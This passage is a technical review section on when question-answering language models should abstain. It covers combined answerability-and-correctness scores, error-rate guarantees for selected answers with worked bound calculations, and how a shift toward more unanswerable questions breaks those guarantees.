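### The case for one combined score

If all errors are equally bad, a system needs only the overall probability that its answer would be right to decide whether to answer. The best single score is therefore a · p, where a is the probability that the question is answerable and p is the probability that the answer is right if the question is answerable. Using separate thresholds for a and p can lead to worse choices. Suppose both thresholds are 0.75. The system will answer when a and p are both 0.76, which gives a 58% chance of being right, but abstain when a is 0.70 and p is 0.99, even though answering would give a 69% chance.

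One score can also allow for errors with different costs. If answering an unanswerable question costs c_U and a wrong answer to an answerable one costs c_W, the expected cost of answering is

(1 − a) · c_U + a · (1 − p) · c_W.

The system can compare this one number with the cost of abstaining.

Phillips and colleagues combined measures such as semantic entropy with a classifier that used hidden states to predict whether the answer would be right. Neither was consistently better alone. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the classifier for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 versus 0.81) but a lower one for Qwen3-4B (0.84 versus 0.89). Across four models and three datasets, the combined score generally improved both the choice of which questions to answer and control of the error rate. The clearest exception involved semantic entropy on a difficult medical dataset. All the questions had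 reference answers, so these results do not show how well the method detects unanswerable questions.

Wagner's learned combination was designed to detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions, and it kept 13 of Llama's 16 right answers, one more than the two-threshold policy. Wagner accepts that a combination is better when the only aim is to keep more right answers, but argues that it can't give separate guarantees for the two kinds of error. But the paper contradicts this by reporting separate bounds on the two error rates, R_U and R_W, for the learned combination. An evaluator can measure both rates for any policy if the test questions have the necessary labels.

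A combined score does not show why the system abstained, which the system needs to know when choosing between asking the user and searching. A developer can keep the two original scores for that choice and use the combined score only to decide whether to answer.

### What a guarantee promises

Split conformal prediction is a common way to add a guarantee to an uncertain model by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. A developer uses labelled questions to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer for, say, 90% of future questions. If a question has no right answer, no set can contain one.

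For a system that gives one answer or abstains, a more useful guarantee limits the error rate among the answers given. Dong and Shinnou search for a threshold much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, but with any uncertainty score. They choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping an upper bound on the error rate below a limit α. If a threshold accepts n labelled answers and k of them are wrong, one version of the bound is

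k / n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n),

where γ is the chance that the bound is too low. With 10 errors in 200 accepted answers and γ = 0.05, the observed error rate is 5% and the bound is 13.7%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact probabilities of each number of errors, is about 8.3%. A developer with a 10% limit could therefore use this threshold with the second bound but not the first.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ when testing K thresholds, Dong and Shinnou's theorem uses γ = δ/K for each. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound in the example rises to about 11%, and the threshold no longer passes. Dong and Shinnou omit this correction in their experiments, arguing that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold, but their theorem doesn't cover this omission.

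The resulting guarantee is

P(no threshold passes, or the error rate is at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random choice of labelled questions. It doesn't mean that each answer is right with probability at least 1 − α, or that a threshold that passes is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If thresholds rarely pass, a large share of those that do may have passed by chance. For example, with a 5% error limit on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, only 14 of 100 random splits produced a threshold for Vicuna 13B, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%.

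The method worked better when the model and the uncertainty score were good enough to meet the error limit. On TriviaQA, with a 5% limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of questions with an average error rate of 4.2%. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the limit is unattainable.

### When the mix of questions changes

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, these guarantees hold only for questions similar to those in the labelled sample. They can therefore fail just because users start asking more unanswerable questions.

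Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of answerable questions, with 5% of those answers wrong, and 30% of unanswerable ones. If a share s of all questions is unanswerable, selective risk is

[0.60 · 0.05 · (1 − s) + 0.30 · s] / [0.60 · (1 − s) + 0.30 · s].

The table shows how this changes with s.

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 5.0% |
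| 5% | 58.5% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 57% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 54% | 15.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 36.7% |

A developer who set the threshold when 5% of questions were unanswerable could have certified a 10% error limit with enough labelled examples. The system would exceed that limit once more than 10% of questions were unanswerable. More examples from the original mix would make the 7.4% estimate more precise but would not prevent this. Dong and Shinnou tested their method only on datasets with reference answers, so their results correspond to the first row.

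Wagner's limit on R_U is less sensitive to the mix because it applies only to unanswerable questions. In this example, the system answers 30% of them in every row. The limit would still fail if users started asking other kinds of unanswerable questions. When Lavi and colleagues applied thresholds from reading datasets to CREPE, F1 was 36 to 46. It rose to 59 to 62 only after they reset the thresholds using CREPE questions.

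If only the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions has changed, a developer can estimate selective risk by combining the rates for each class with the new shares. To find those shares, someone has to label a sample of recent questions by class.
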